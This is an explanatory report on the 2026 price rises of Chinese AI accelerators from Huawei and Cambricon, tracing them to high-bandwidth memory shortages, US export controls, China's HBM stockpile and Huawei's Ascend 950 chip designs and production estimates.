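# The AI chip price rises at Huawei and Cambricon in September 2026 and the shortage of high-bandwidth memory

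## AI accelerators, high-bandwidth memory and the companies involved

Four Chinese makers of AI chips, Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, raised their prices by 20% to 50% over two months in the summer of 2026, depending on the chip and the contract, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (10 September 2026). Reuters cited three unnamed people, who blamed the soaring cost of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips.

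None of the four companies answered Reuters, but Cambricon told the 21st Century Business Herald, a Chinese newspaper, that it had published no news of price rises and that investors should rely on its official announcements. Cambricon did not deny the price rises in this reply, which was reported in *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*, an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网).

### The parts of an accelerator

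An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. It does these calculations on a logic die, a flat piece of silicon. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, puts the largest possible die at about 850 square millimetres, roughly the size of a large postage stamp. To get more area, designers place several dies side by side. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of memory in its Blackwell processor.

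A logic die has room for only a little memory. The rest is DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. HBM is DRAM whose makers stack the dies on top of one another and give each stack a very wide connection to the logic die. This connection carries a lot of data because it has many wires, each running at a modest speed. In HBM3, the generation of 2022, each stack has 1,024 data lines that each carry up to 6.4 gigabits a second, and 1,024 × 6.4 ÷ 8 gives 819 gigabytes (GB) a second. These specifications come from *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, by two Google engineers, Ma and Patterson (2026). The same calculation gives 461 GB a second for the older HBM2E and up to 1,254 for HBM3E. HBM4, new in 2026, has twice as many lines and reaches 2,048 GB a second.

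An accelerator carries several stacks, with a combined bandwidth of terabytes per second (TB/s). Other kinds of DRAM have much less bandwidth. In a rough comparison by Ma and Patterson, one HBM4 stack delivers 1,638 GB a second and one LPDDR5 module delivers 51. LPDDR, a cheaper DRAM made mainly for phones, can replace HBM in some chips, but it would take about 32 of these modules to match the bandwidth of one HBM4 stack.

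As Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) explain in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, an ordinary circuit board cannot hold the wires between the logic die and the HBM at the necessary density. Manufacturers therefore mount both on an interposer, usually a thin slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. The HBM stacks have to sit right against the edge of the logic die, and only two of its four edges are available because the other two carry the chip's links to the outside. Manufacturers build memory upwards because of this lack of room. The finished package goes onto a card or board with its power supply and other components. Reuters' prices are for single cards and boards.

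### Making HBM

HBM is made from DRAM wafers, discs of silicon that each hold many dies. The manufacturer etches narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias will carry power and data up and down the stack. The manufacturer then puts tiny metal bumps on both faces of the wafer, fixes the wafer to a temporary carrier, and grinds the back away until the copper shows. Only the top die can do without vias. After cutting up the wafer, the manufacturer stacks the dies on a base die, joins the bumps with heat, and fills the gaps between the layers. The base die handles traffic with the processor. Each DRAM die connects to only some of the stack's data lines, and the stack works as a set of independent channels that together keep all the lines busy, according to *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026).

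An HBM4 stack from SK Hynix, the South Korean memory maker, is 0.775 millimetres high and has more than 20,000 vias and over 16,000 bumps on its base, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Fitting more layers into a limited height requires thinner dies, and thin dies warp and break. For one of its twelve-die products, SK Hynix made the dies 40% thinner than before and the gaps between them 13% narrower, and had to develop a way to stop the wafers from bending.

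Ordinary DRAM needs none of this, and a factory gets more usable memory from a wafer of it than from a wafer of HBM. The vias in HBM take up space. Patel and colleagues compare SK Hynix's HBM3, which stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, with one of the company's ordinary DDR4 dies, which stores 0.296. HBM3 therefore holds little more than half as much in the same area of silicon, before any losses in production.

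Taller stacks also have a lower yield, the share of manufactured units that work, because one bad joint can spoil a stack. If each joining step succeeds 99% of the time, about 92% of stacks that take eight steps will work (0.99 to the eighth power), compared with about 89% for twelve steps and 85% for sixteen. Patel and colleagues warn that this calculation is too simple, since small flaws that would pass in a few layers can add up to a failure higher in the stack. They also think that the worse losses come earlier, on the wafer, because it is difficult to make vias that can deliver enough power to the upper dies.

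SK Hynix tests every finished stack before it goes on the interposer, because a faulty one is expensive to discover once it sits beside good parts. Separate, specialised factories then join the memory and logic. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, lists HBM supply and the capacity for interposers and stacking among the factors that have repeatedly held back accelerator production.

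To convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, a company has to buy the machines that form the vias, which Patel and colleagues identify as the main bottleneck. SK Hynix and Samsung Electronics of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the advanced end of the market. Epoch AI estimates that ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, was producing little HBM at the start of 2026. US rules have restricted exports of HBM to China since December 2024.

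HBM was already getting more expensive before the general surge in memory prices in 2026. Ma and Patterson calculate that its price per gigabyte rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, which they attribute to the growing difficulty of manufacturing and packaging taller stacks of denser dies. The price per gigabyte of ordinary DDR4 fell by about half between 2022 and 2025.

### Why bandwidth limits a language model

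Chip designers pay for HBM because language models repeatedly read large amounts of data from memory as they produce text. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The accelerator answers a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. The logic die has to fetch the weights from memory again for every new token, along with the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the conversation so far.

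Suppose that a model's weights take up 70 GB (70 billion weights of one byte each, say), that each token requires one complete reading of them, and that the KV cache is small enough to ignore. Memory with a bandwidth of 4 TB/s delivers 4,000 GB a second. That is enough for 4,000 ÷ 70, or about 57 readings, so one user can get at most 57 tokens a second. With 1.6 TB/s the limit is 1,600 ÷ 70, or about 23. The two bandwidths belong to a pair of Huawei chips, the Ascend 950DT and the Ascend 950PR, which use the same logic die. (Many recent models use only part of their weights for any one token, in which case only that part counts.)

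The speed of the logic die makes almost no difference here. A token takes roughly two operations per weight, or 140 billion. Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, said in a September 2025 speech that the Ascend 950 performs 1 PFLOPS, or a million billion operations a second, in 8-bit arithmetic (Xu, 2025, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, published by Huawei). At that rate, the arithmetic for one token takes 0.14 milliseconds. Reading the weights takes 17.5 milliseconds even at 4 TB/s, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

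Operators recover much of this waste by batching, which means serving many users at the same time. The chip reads the weights once and uses them to produce one token for each user. Schreiber, writing for the German AI company Aleph Alpha, describes reading the weights as a fixed amount of work in each decode step, shared by the whole batch. With 32 users, the 4 TB/s chip could in principle produce about 1,800 tokens a second in total, but no more than 57 for any one user.

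Each user in a batch has a separate KV cache, which must be read in addition to the shared weights. If each cache takes 1 GB, a batch of 32 raises the reading per step from 70 GB to 102 GB. Each user's limit drops to 39 tokens a second, and the total to about 1,250. The caches also take up memory. Huawei announced 144 GB for the 950DT, which leaves room for 74 such caches alongside the weights. Memory would therefore run out before the batch reached about 125, the size at which arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights alone. Longer conversations make these limits tighter because their caches are larger. Batching thus eases the bandwidth limit but increases the demand for memory capacity. Because of this trade-off, *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, specifies HBM3 for the decode chip.

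Slow memory affects prefill much less, because the chip reads the weights once for all the tokens in the prompt. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the same 70 GB model needs about 0.28 seconds of arithmetic at Huawei's rated speed. Reading the weights takes 0.02 seconds at 4 TB/s and 0.04 seconds at 1.6 TB/s, so the logic die is the bottleneck in both cases. All of these figures are best cases, because real chips fall short of their rated speeds. But the difference between the stages is large enough to remain at real speeds, and operators often run prefill and decode on different servers, so a company short of HBM has good reason to save it for decode.

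### The companies and their chips

Chinese suppliers delivered 1.65 million AI processors in 2025 and took 41% of China's AI server market, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in Peddie (2026), *Cambricon doubles revenue on domestic AI demand*. Nvidia's share, once close to 95%, has fallen below 60%.

Huawei delivered some 812,000 units, about half of the Chinese total. The Shenzhen company, better known abroad for telecoms equipment and phones, sells its Ascend accelerators as cards and in large linked systems that work together on one task. It had shipped more than 1,000 of these systems to over 370 customers by September 2026, its rotating chairman David Wang said in a speech covered in AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Huawei also rents out computing power. Its cloud division set launch dates of 30 September in China and 30 November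 in other countries for a service on Ascend 950 clusters, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

Cambricon is much smaller. It began in 2016 as a spin-off of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and is based in Beijing. It delivered an estimated 116,000 accelerators in 2025, its first profitable year, and aims to deliver 500,000 in 2026. Its third-quarter revenue doubled from a year earlier to 3.5 billion yuan. Cambricon depends on very few buyers. One client brought in roughly 80% of revenue in the first half of 2025, and Chinese media identify ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the dominant customer. Both Cambricon and Huawei design their own logic dies and rely on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to manufacture them.

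MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX sell graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of accelerator that Nvidia also makes. Former engineers of the American chipmaker AMD founded MetaX in 2020. It listed in Shanghai in December 2025 and was still losing money in the first quarter of 2026, on revenue of 562 million yuan. Iluvatar CoreX ranks third among ByteDance's domestic suppliers, behind Huawei and Cambricon, according to Reuters' sources. In October 2026 it demonstrated its newest GPU, the Tiangai 300, side by side with Nvidia's H200, an event that the technology site Leiphone covered in 雷峰网's *天数智芯天垓300实测对标H200，国产GPU接下来拼什么？*

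Five chips from Huawei and Cambricon matter most for the price rises. Two of them, Huawei's 950DT and the next Cambricon chip, which Reuters calls the 690, had not been formally launched when Reuters published its report, although customers were already receiving quotes. Huawei had scheduled the 950DT for the last quarter of the year. The brokerage Guohai Securities wrote in August that the 690 had been in mass production since early 2026, as 观察者网 noted. Both this and the Reuters account can be true, since a manufacturer can produce a chip and supply selected customers before announcing it.

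| Chip | Maker | Status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | On sale, in wide use since 2025 | Training and running models |
| Ascend 950PR | Huawei | On sale, in mass production since early 2026 | Prefill; recommendation systems for shops and media |
| Ascend 950DT | Huawei | Scheduled for the fourth quarter of 2026 | Decode; training |
| 590 | Cambricon | On sale, flagship as of September 2026 | General AI work in data centres |
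| 690 | Cambricon | Not formally launched as of September 2026 | Successor to the 590 |

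## US limits on memory exports and China's stockpile, December 2024 to 2025

Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, used mostly South Korean memory. Chinese companies bought more than half of their stock of it in December 2024, after the United States announced limits on exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China but before exporters had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, set the limits in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

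The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but exporters had until 31 December to comply with the part on HBM. Chinese-designed AI chips relied on imported HBM, and BIS said it wanted to slow China's efforts to produce its own advanced AI chips.

### What the rule controls

The rule sets its limit by "memory bandwidth density" rather than by HBM generation. This density is the bandwidth of a stack in GB a second divided by its area in square millimetres. If the stack comes inside a package, the exporter uses the bandwidth and area of the package. Memory with a density above 2 needs a licence for export to China. BIS stated that all HBM then in production was above this limit. To stay below it, an HBM2E stack with a bandwidth of 461 GB a second would need an area of more than 230 square millimetres, or a square about 15 millimetres on each side.

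BIS limited bandwidth density, or bandwidth per unit of area, rather than total bandwidth because chip designers could have avoided a total limit by using more and smaller stacks. A stack half the size has half the bandwidth and half the area, so its density is the same. The density limit also does not cover ordinary DRAM. An LPDDR5 module that delivers 51 GB a second would have to fit into about 25 square millimetres to reach it.

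The HBM limit does not cover memory already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. BIS applies its processor rules to those packages instead. HBM attached only to a control die still counts as HBM. The processor rules use a score called total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 4,800, and a data-centre chip with that score is always controlled. Chips with more performance per square millimetre can be controlled from a score of 1,600, according to the full list entry reprinted in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A processor slow enough to fall outside these rules could therefore be exported to China with its HBM.

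The US can regulate South Korean memory because its foreign direct product rules cover goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or machines. One of these rules applies to foreign-made HBM if the product and the buyer meet its criteria (Covington, 2024). Few chip factories can do without American machines. In a passage on chipmaking equipment in the December rule, BIS wrote that any chip can be presumed to come from a factory with at least one relevant American tool. SK Hynix and Samsung therefore need a US licence to sell HBM to China, even if the memory never passes through the United States.

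BIS presumes that it will refuse a licence for buyers headquartered in China and for their subsidiaries in other countries. Foreign companies with operations in China can expect approval.

A narrow exception covers slower HBM, with a density below 3.3. BIS's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* allows companies from the US and allied countries to send this memory to packaging factories in China without a licence, provided that the finished chips stay within the limits for processors. The chip's designer must buy the memory directly, and no distributor may handle it. If the packaging factory does not belong to a US or allied company, the exporter must get the finished chips back and count the stacks in them. The exporter must resolve any discrepancy of more than 1% before shipping more. A separate temporary licence, mainly for products that will end up outside China, expires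 on 31 December 2026.

The December rule also restricts machines that China would need to make its own HBM. These include machines that quickly and precisely etch through-silicon vias at least ten times as deep as they are wide, and machines that expose the vias from the back of the wafer.

In January 2025, BIS (2025) widened its definition of advanced DRAM because the old one missed some factories it was meant to cover. Factories that make advanced DRAM face limits on what equipment they can import and what help they can get from Americans. The new definition lowered the density threshold from 0.288 to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre and added a test for dies with more than 3,000 vias. The via test matters for HBM because SK Hynix's HBM3, at 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, would fall below even the new density threshold.

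### Buying before the deadline

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Samsung shipped 11.4 million stacks of HBM directly to China, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline. It counts 13 million stacks when other suppliers and routes are included.

The buyers had months of warning about the limits from the US government and the press. Samsung had spare memory because it had failed to enter the supply chain for Western accelerators. It sold the stacks to Chinese customers, who passed them on to Huawei. The HBM limits did not yet apply to Samsung in December because the rule included a grace period.

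According to Epoch AI, most of Samsung's stacks were eight-layer HBM2E. The controls' density limit covers HBM2E, although Patel and colleagues describe the controls as covering only more advanced memory. Epoch AI also starts from 13 million stacks and assumes each holds 16 GB, for a total of 208 million GB. A 910C has 128 GB of memory, or eight such stacks. If every stack had gone into a working 910C, the stacks would have been enough for about 1.6 million chips, the same figure Patel and colleagues give.

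Epoch AI estimates that a much smaller stockpile remained at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks and that 80% of chips survive packaging. At that yield, a working 910C uses up an average of ten stacks instead of eight, and a working 910B, the older chip with 64 GB, uses up five instead of four. Epoch AI subtracts the memory in the chips that Huawei produced in late 2024 and 2025.

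| Step in Epoch AI's estimate | Millions of stacks |
|---|---|
| Chinese purchases before the deadline | 13.0 |
| Huawei's share, at 80% | 10.4 |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs, at five each | 1.5 |
| Used for 610,000 910Cs, at ten each | 6.1 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

At ten stacks each, the remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. This result depends heavily on Huawei's share, for which Epoch AI offers no direct evidence. If the share were 70% instead of 80%, 1.5 million stacks would remain, enough for 150,000 chips, and at 90%, 4.1 million would remain, enough for 410,000. The calculation also relies on the figure of 13 million being correct.

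Epoch AI then raises its estimate to 430,000 chips because it assumes that about 150,000 of the 910Cs made in 2025 used smuggled memory, which saved the stockpiled memory those chips would otherwise have needed. It calls its smuggling figures highly speculative.

At roughly its 2025 pace, Huawei would use up the memory for 280,000 chips in about half a year, and the memory for 430,000 in eight or nine months. Huawei had little reason to save the old HBM2E stacks for its next chip, the 950DT, which has room for only four. Four HBM2E stacks deliver about 1.8 TB/s, less than half of the 4 TB/s that Huawei announced for the chip. Epoch AI therefore assumed that Huawei would put the remaining stacks into 910Cs and run out of them during 2026.

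### Foreign logic dies and the memory bottleneck

The 910C's logic dies were often foreign too. A teardown found dies made by TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, alongside HBM from Samsung or SK Hynix. Epoch AI writes that Huawei got around US controls in 2024 by buying roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies. Since each 910C contains two, that would be enough for about 1.45 million chips before any losses, slightly fewer than the memory stockpile could supply.

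Huawei entered 2025 with large stocks of TSMC dies and foreign high-bandwidth memory. Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that it could replace only the dies at scale from within China. They expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months, but thought SMIC would be able to take over by then. They estimated SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and thought Huawei needed no more than 20,000 a month for its Ascend chips. SMIC's yields were poor, especially for dies as large as Huawei's, and it had been giving most of its advanced capacity to smaller phone chips, which made better business sense. But they thought yields would improve and SMIC could shift capacity to Ascend.

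HBM had no such replacement. CXMT was expected to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Huawei 910C chips. It had not yet installed the machines to convert its ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, although it had bought years' worth of equipment in 2024 because it expected BIS to add it to the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. BIS ultimately did not add it.

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to produce 805,000 chips in 2025 and 300,000 in 2026. They estimated that it could produce 1,175,000 in 2025 and more than 5 million in 2026 if every logic die had memory to go with it. The last figure is best read as a ceiling, since it depends on SMIC expanding as forecast and on there being no other shortages, such as in packaging.

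Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei could not make even a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and they considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models. Epoch AI later estimated the total at 1.5 million, but half of these were 950PRs, which probably contain no HBM, and another 430,000 were 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled memory. The forecast of total output was therefore too low, but the argument about memory holds up better. Epoch AI also considers HBM the main limit on Huawei in 2026, though it takes its figures for CXMT's capacity from SemiAnalysis, so the two analyses are not fully independent.

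Patel and colleagues were not neutral about the policy. They wanted the US to keep all HBM out of China and to blacklist CXMT.

### The trade talks and later rules

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that China wanted the US to ease its HBM controls as part of a trade deal, before a possible summit between the two countries' presidents. Reuters and TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly to Unveil AI Breakthrough, Potentially Cutting China’s HBM Reliance* (2025) relayed the report.

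Patel and colleagues treated China's request for HBM as evidence for their argument, because China had not also asked for access to TSMC or for the lithography machines that print circuits on chips. The request is consistent with a memory shortage, although a government may also ask for what it thinks it can get. The US had already shown that it would bargain over chips. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had said that allowing Nvidia to resume sales to China was necessary to restart Chinese shipments of rare earths and magnets.

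The concession China got on chips was for finished processors. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the US would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25% fee. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the policy law in January 2026. BIS now decides case by case on export licenses for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Previously, its default was to refuse them.

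As a result, a Chinese company could hope to get an American accelerator with more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 950DT, but Huawei still could not expect a licence to buy the same HBM for its own chips.

BIS changed its rules several more times in 2026, mostly to deal with finished chips and the companies that design or use them:

- In April, BIS (2026) gave designers of advanced logic chips until 31 December to apply for approved status, which makes it easier for foundries to ship their chips.
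- On 31 May, it confirmed that advanced AI chips need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent company is based in China, wherever the buyer itself is, as reported in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). The December 2024 rule had already treated HBM this way.
- On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced licence requirements for chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion to China. Data centres anywhere in the world will also need a licence to rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews.

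The US controls on HBM itself remained in place after the talks and still restricted shipments of foreign HBM to China in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026).

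## Huawei's chips designed around scarce memory, September 2025 to mid-2026

Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next AI chips would use its own HBM. Its stock of Samsung memory was running down, and US rules blocked it from buying more. Xu presented two types of memory at the company's annual conference in Shanghai on 18 September. HiBL 1.0, a low-cost memory for the Ascend 950PR, would hold 128 GB and deliver 1.6 TB/s. HiZQ 2.0, for the Ascend 950DT, would hold 144 GB and deliver 4 TB/s. The HiBL figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* (2025), which called the roadmap Huawei's first official plan of its kind.

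Xu promised a new generation every year, each with double the computing power of the last. The Ascend 960 is due at the end of 2027 and the 970 at the end of 2028. The memory has to improve at a similar pace. The 960 is to have twice the memory capacity and bandwidth of the 950, and Huawei projects 14.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth for the 970. Epoch AI infers from this that Huawei expects its suppliers' memory to reach a level between HBM3E and HBM4 by the end of 2028.

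### One logic die, two chips

The 950PR and the 950DT share a logic die, so they differ mainly in their memory. Xu explained that the 950PR handles prefill and recommendation systems, which need less memory bandwidth, while the 950DT handles decode and training, which need a lot.

The announced figures fit this well. With weights of one byte each, the 950PR must process about 312 tokens at once for the arithmetic to take as long as reading the weights, compared with 125 for the 950DT. Long prompts have far more tokens than either number, so they gain almost nothing from faster memory, while decode with small batches can run up to 2.5 times as fast on the 950DT.

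The 950PR's memory is also slower than that of Huawei's previous chip. *AMLA* (2025), a paper on speeding up language models on Ascend hardware, lists 64 GB and 1.6 TB/s for each of the Ascend 910's two dies, which makes 128 GB and 3.2 TB/s in total. The older chip therefore has the same memory capacity as the 950PR and twice the bandwidth.

Epoch AI concludes that Huawei split the 950 into two versions to save scarce HBM for the work that needs it most. The schedule fits this, since the 950PR came first, when CXMT was producing very little HBM, and the 950DT was to follow as CXMT expanded. Xu gave cost as the reason, saying that HiBL would reduce what customers spend on prefill hardware. The two reasons are compatible, and the design would make some sense even without a shortage. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, for example, has similar computing power to the 950PR and the same 1.6 TB/s of memory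 bandwidth, and it uses GDDR7, a memory made for graphics cards.

Huawei also changed the logic die to waste less bandwidth. Its earlier chips fetched data from memory in 512-byte blocks, and the 950 can fetch 128-byte blocks. If a program needs 128 bytes from each of many scattered places, the older chips waste three quarters of every fetch. Recommendation systems often look up data this way.

The 950 also saves memory by supporting 4-bit arithmetic. The weights of a 70-billion-weight model take 35 GB at 4 bits, instead of 70 GB at 8 bits. The 950PR could read those 35 GB about 46 times a second, as often as the 910C can read 70 GB. Huawei's customers can therefore make up for the 950PR's halved bandwidth if their models still work well enough at the lower precision.

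### Smaller logic dies

A 910C contains two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and a 950 contains two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to improve yield, because it has to rely much more on SMIC for the 950 than it did for the 910C. The 950 probably uses SMIC's N+3 process, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026).

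SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it prints the finest patterns in several passes. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone chip made with SMIC's N+3 process for SemiAnalysis. They found that SMIC had matched the density of TSMC's N6 process, but with manufacturing that was more complex, less efficient and harder to control.

A single defect can ruin a die, so yield falls exponentially as dies get larger. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, but only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density. The same formula gives yields of about 18% for a die the size of the 910C's and 35% for one the size of the 950's. A wafer also has room for about 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies, so it would produce roughly 3.3 times as many good ones. The 70% is an assumption, and SMIC's actual yields could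 be better or worse, but smaller dies help most when a process has many defects.

The 950PR has about 40% less logic silicon than the 910C, but its raw computing power is slightly higher, according to Reuters' sources in BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei’s new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba* (2026).

### The chips as sold

Huawei launched the 950PR on the Atlas 350 card on 20 March 2026, at a Shenzhen conference for its business partners. The card has 112 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 1.4 TB/s and uses 600 watts, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026). It performs 1.56 PFLOPS in 4-bit arithmetic, below the 2 PFLOPS Xu had announced.

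Both memory figures are exactly seven eighths of the announced ones. A chip with eight equal memory modules would have these figures if one module were missing or switched off. Manufacturers often switch off faulty parts so they can sell more of the chips they make. This could also explain the lower computing power, though this is a guess.

In late March, Reuters' sources expected volume production to start in April, but the Financial Times later reported that it had started in March, according to Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026).

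The 950DT also comes with less memory than Huawei first announced. Huawei lists a server, the Atlas 650E, with eight 950DTs and 768 GB of HBM, or 96 GB per chip, still with 4 TB/s of bandwidth each. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's documentation describes four HBM stacks per chip and lists versions with 96 GB and 144 GB at the same speed. The smaller version more likely has shorter stacks, with eight layers of DRAM instead of twelve, which store less but are just as fast because they have the same number of data lines. It cannot be missing a stack, because three of the four stacks would give 108 GB and 3 TB/s.

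CXMT is also more likely to be able to make eight-layer memory stacks than twelve-layer ones. But the smaller version can serve fewer users at once. If a model's weights take up 70 GB and each user's KV cache takes up 1 GB, it has room for 26 users instead of 74.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | Two of about 665 mm² | Two of about 400 mm² | Two of about 400 mm² |
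| Memory type | HBM, mostly Samsung's | HiBL 1.0 | HiZQ 2.0 |
| Announced memory | 128 GB, 3.2 TB/s | 128 GB, 1.6 TB/s | 144 GB, 4 TB/s |
| Memory in a listed product | 128 GB | 112 GB, 1.4 TB/s | 96 GB, 4 TB/s |
| Main work | Training and running models | Prefill, recommendation | Decode, training |

In June 2026, Chen Lin, a Huawei vice president, said the company planned to install 950DTs in its own cloud in August, TrendForce reported. The general release was still set for the fourth quarter.

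### What HiBL and HiZQ are

Huawei calls both memories HBM but has not disclosed where or how they are made, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). No source for the memory had been named by late November, when Downing (2026) reviewed the industry in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*. "Proprietary" may mean only that Huawei designed the memory and someone else makes it. Huawei does design HBM, and was preparing to disclose a new design in November, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026).

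The main dispute is whether HiBL is a form of HBM. If it is not, about half of the chips that Huawei planned to ship in 2026 do not need HBM.

Sources told Reuters in March that the 950PR uses "traditional DDR memory", the ordinary DRAM found in servers and PCs, and that a more expensive version would have HBM. Xu had mentioned only HiBL for this chip. Epoch AI also doubts that HiBL is HBM and thinks it is closer to LPDDR, based on the chip's production date, its bandwidth and a purported picture of the chip.

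The argument from the date is that in early 2026 CXMT was making plenty of LPDDR but too little HBM for hundreds of thousands of chips. This rules out only Chinese HBM, but Huawei's stock of foreign HBM was also too small. Epoch AI thinks 2.8 million stacks remained, enough for at most 350,000 chips with 128 GB each. That is less than half of the 750,000 950PRs Huawei planned, and it would have left no stacks for the 910C.

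The 950PR's memory bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s is low for HBM. If the chip had eight 16 GB stacks, as the 910C does, each would deliver only 200 GB/s, half of what the 910C's old HBM2E stacks deliver. It would be strange for a company short of HBM to buy or make such slow stacks. HiBL is probably not standard LPDDR either, because reaching 1.6 TB/s would take about 31 of the ordinary LPDDR5 modules that Ma and Patterson describe, which is a lot to fit around one chip. Epoch AI suggests that CXMT may have designed a custom or hybrid memory for Huawei, which would not need to follow an industry standard.

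The picture, if genuine, would be the best evidence. It shows two logic dies in the middle, with large modules above and below them. The modules seem to be memory, but they are too far from the logic dies to be HBM, whose dense wiring works only over very short distances.

The 950PR therefore probably contains no HBM in the usual sense. A teardown could settle the question, as one did for the 910C, according to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*. No teardown of a 950PR appears to be public.

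There is less doubt that HiZQ is HBM. Four stacks that together deliver 4 TB/s average about 1 TB/s each, which is between the speeds of HBM3 (819 GB/s) and the fastest HBM3E (1,254 GB/s). Ordinary DRAM is far slower in the same space.

The manufacturer is harder to identify, but CXMT is the obvious candidate. It had sent HBM samples to Huawei by January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* (2026) described this as surprising because Huawei had announced its own memory types, but it is less surprising if HiZQ is a Huawei design built from CXMT's DRAM.

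Another possible source is SwaySure, a state-controlled memory maker in Shenzhen. In July 2026, *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* relayed reports that Huawei was building and running DRAM factories through a joint venture with SwaySure. The evidence is weak because Huawei denies this and the reports came from other media and analysts' posts. Some of the memory may also be foreign. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) covered a report that Huawei had told some customers to find their own HBM by early November, which suggests that Huawei lacked a secure supply.

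### How many chips Huawei could make in 2026

Epoch AI estimated 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026 by working out how many chips each source of memory could support.

| Chip | Units | Memory | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | HiBL, probably not HBM | Huawei's reported shipping plan |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM | Remaining stockpile and smuggling in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | Model of output at CXMT and the smaller maker XMC |
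| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | Model based on distributors' revenue |

The figure of 750,000 for the 950PR is a planned number rather than an actual count. Two of Reuters' sources gave the same figure in March, before full shipments had started. It is plausible, since the Financial Times reported that most of Huawei's orders for the year were for the 950PR.

Epoch AI's estimate for the 910C is lower than Huawei's earlier target. The Japan Times (2025) reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the chips in 2026, which is 170,000 more than Epoch AI thinks it had memory for. The newspaper also reported that Huawei planned to make at most 1.6 million Ascend dies. Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million chips would need 3 million dies, at two per chip. Dies left over from TSMC could fill part of this gap, and Huawei may have raised its plans after 2025. Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal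 report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units, which matches Epoch AI's total.

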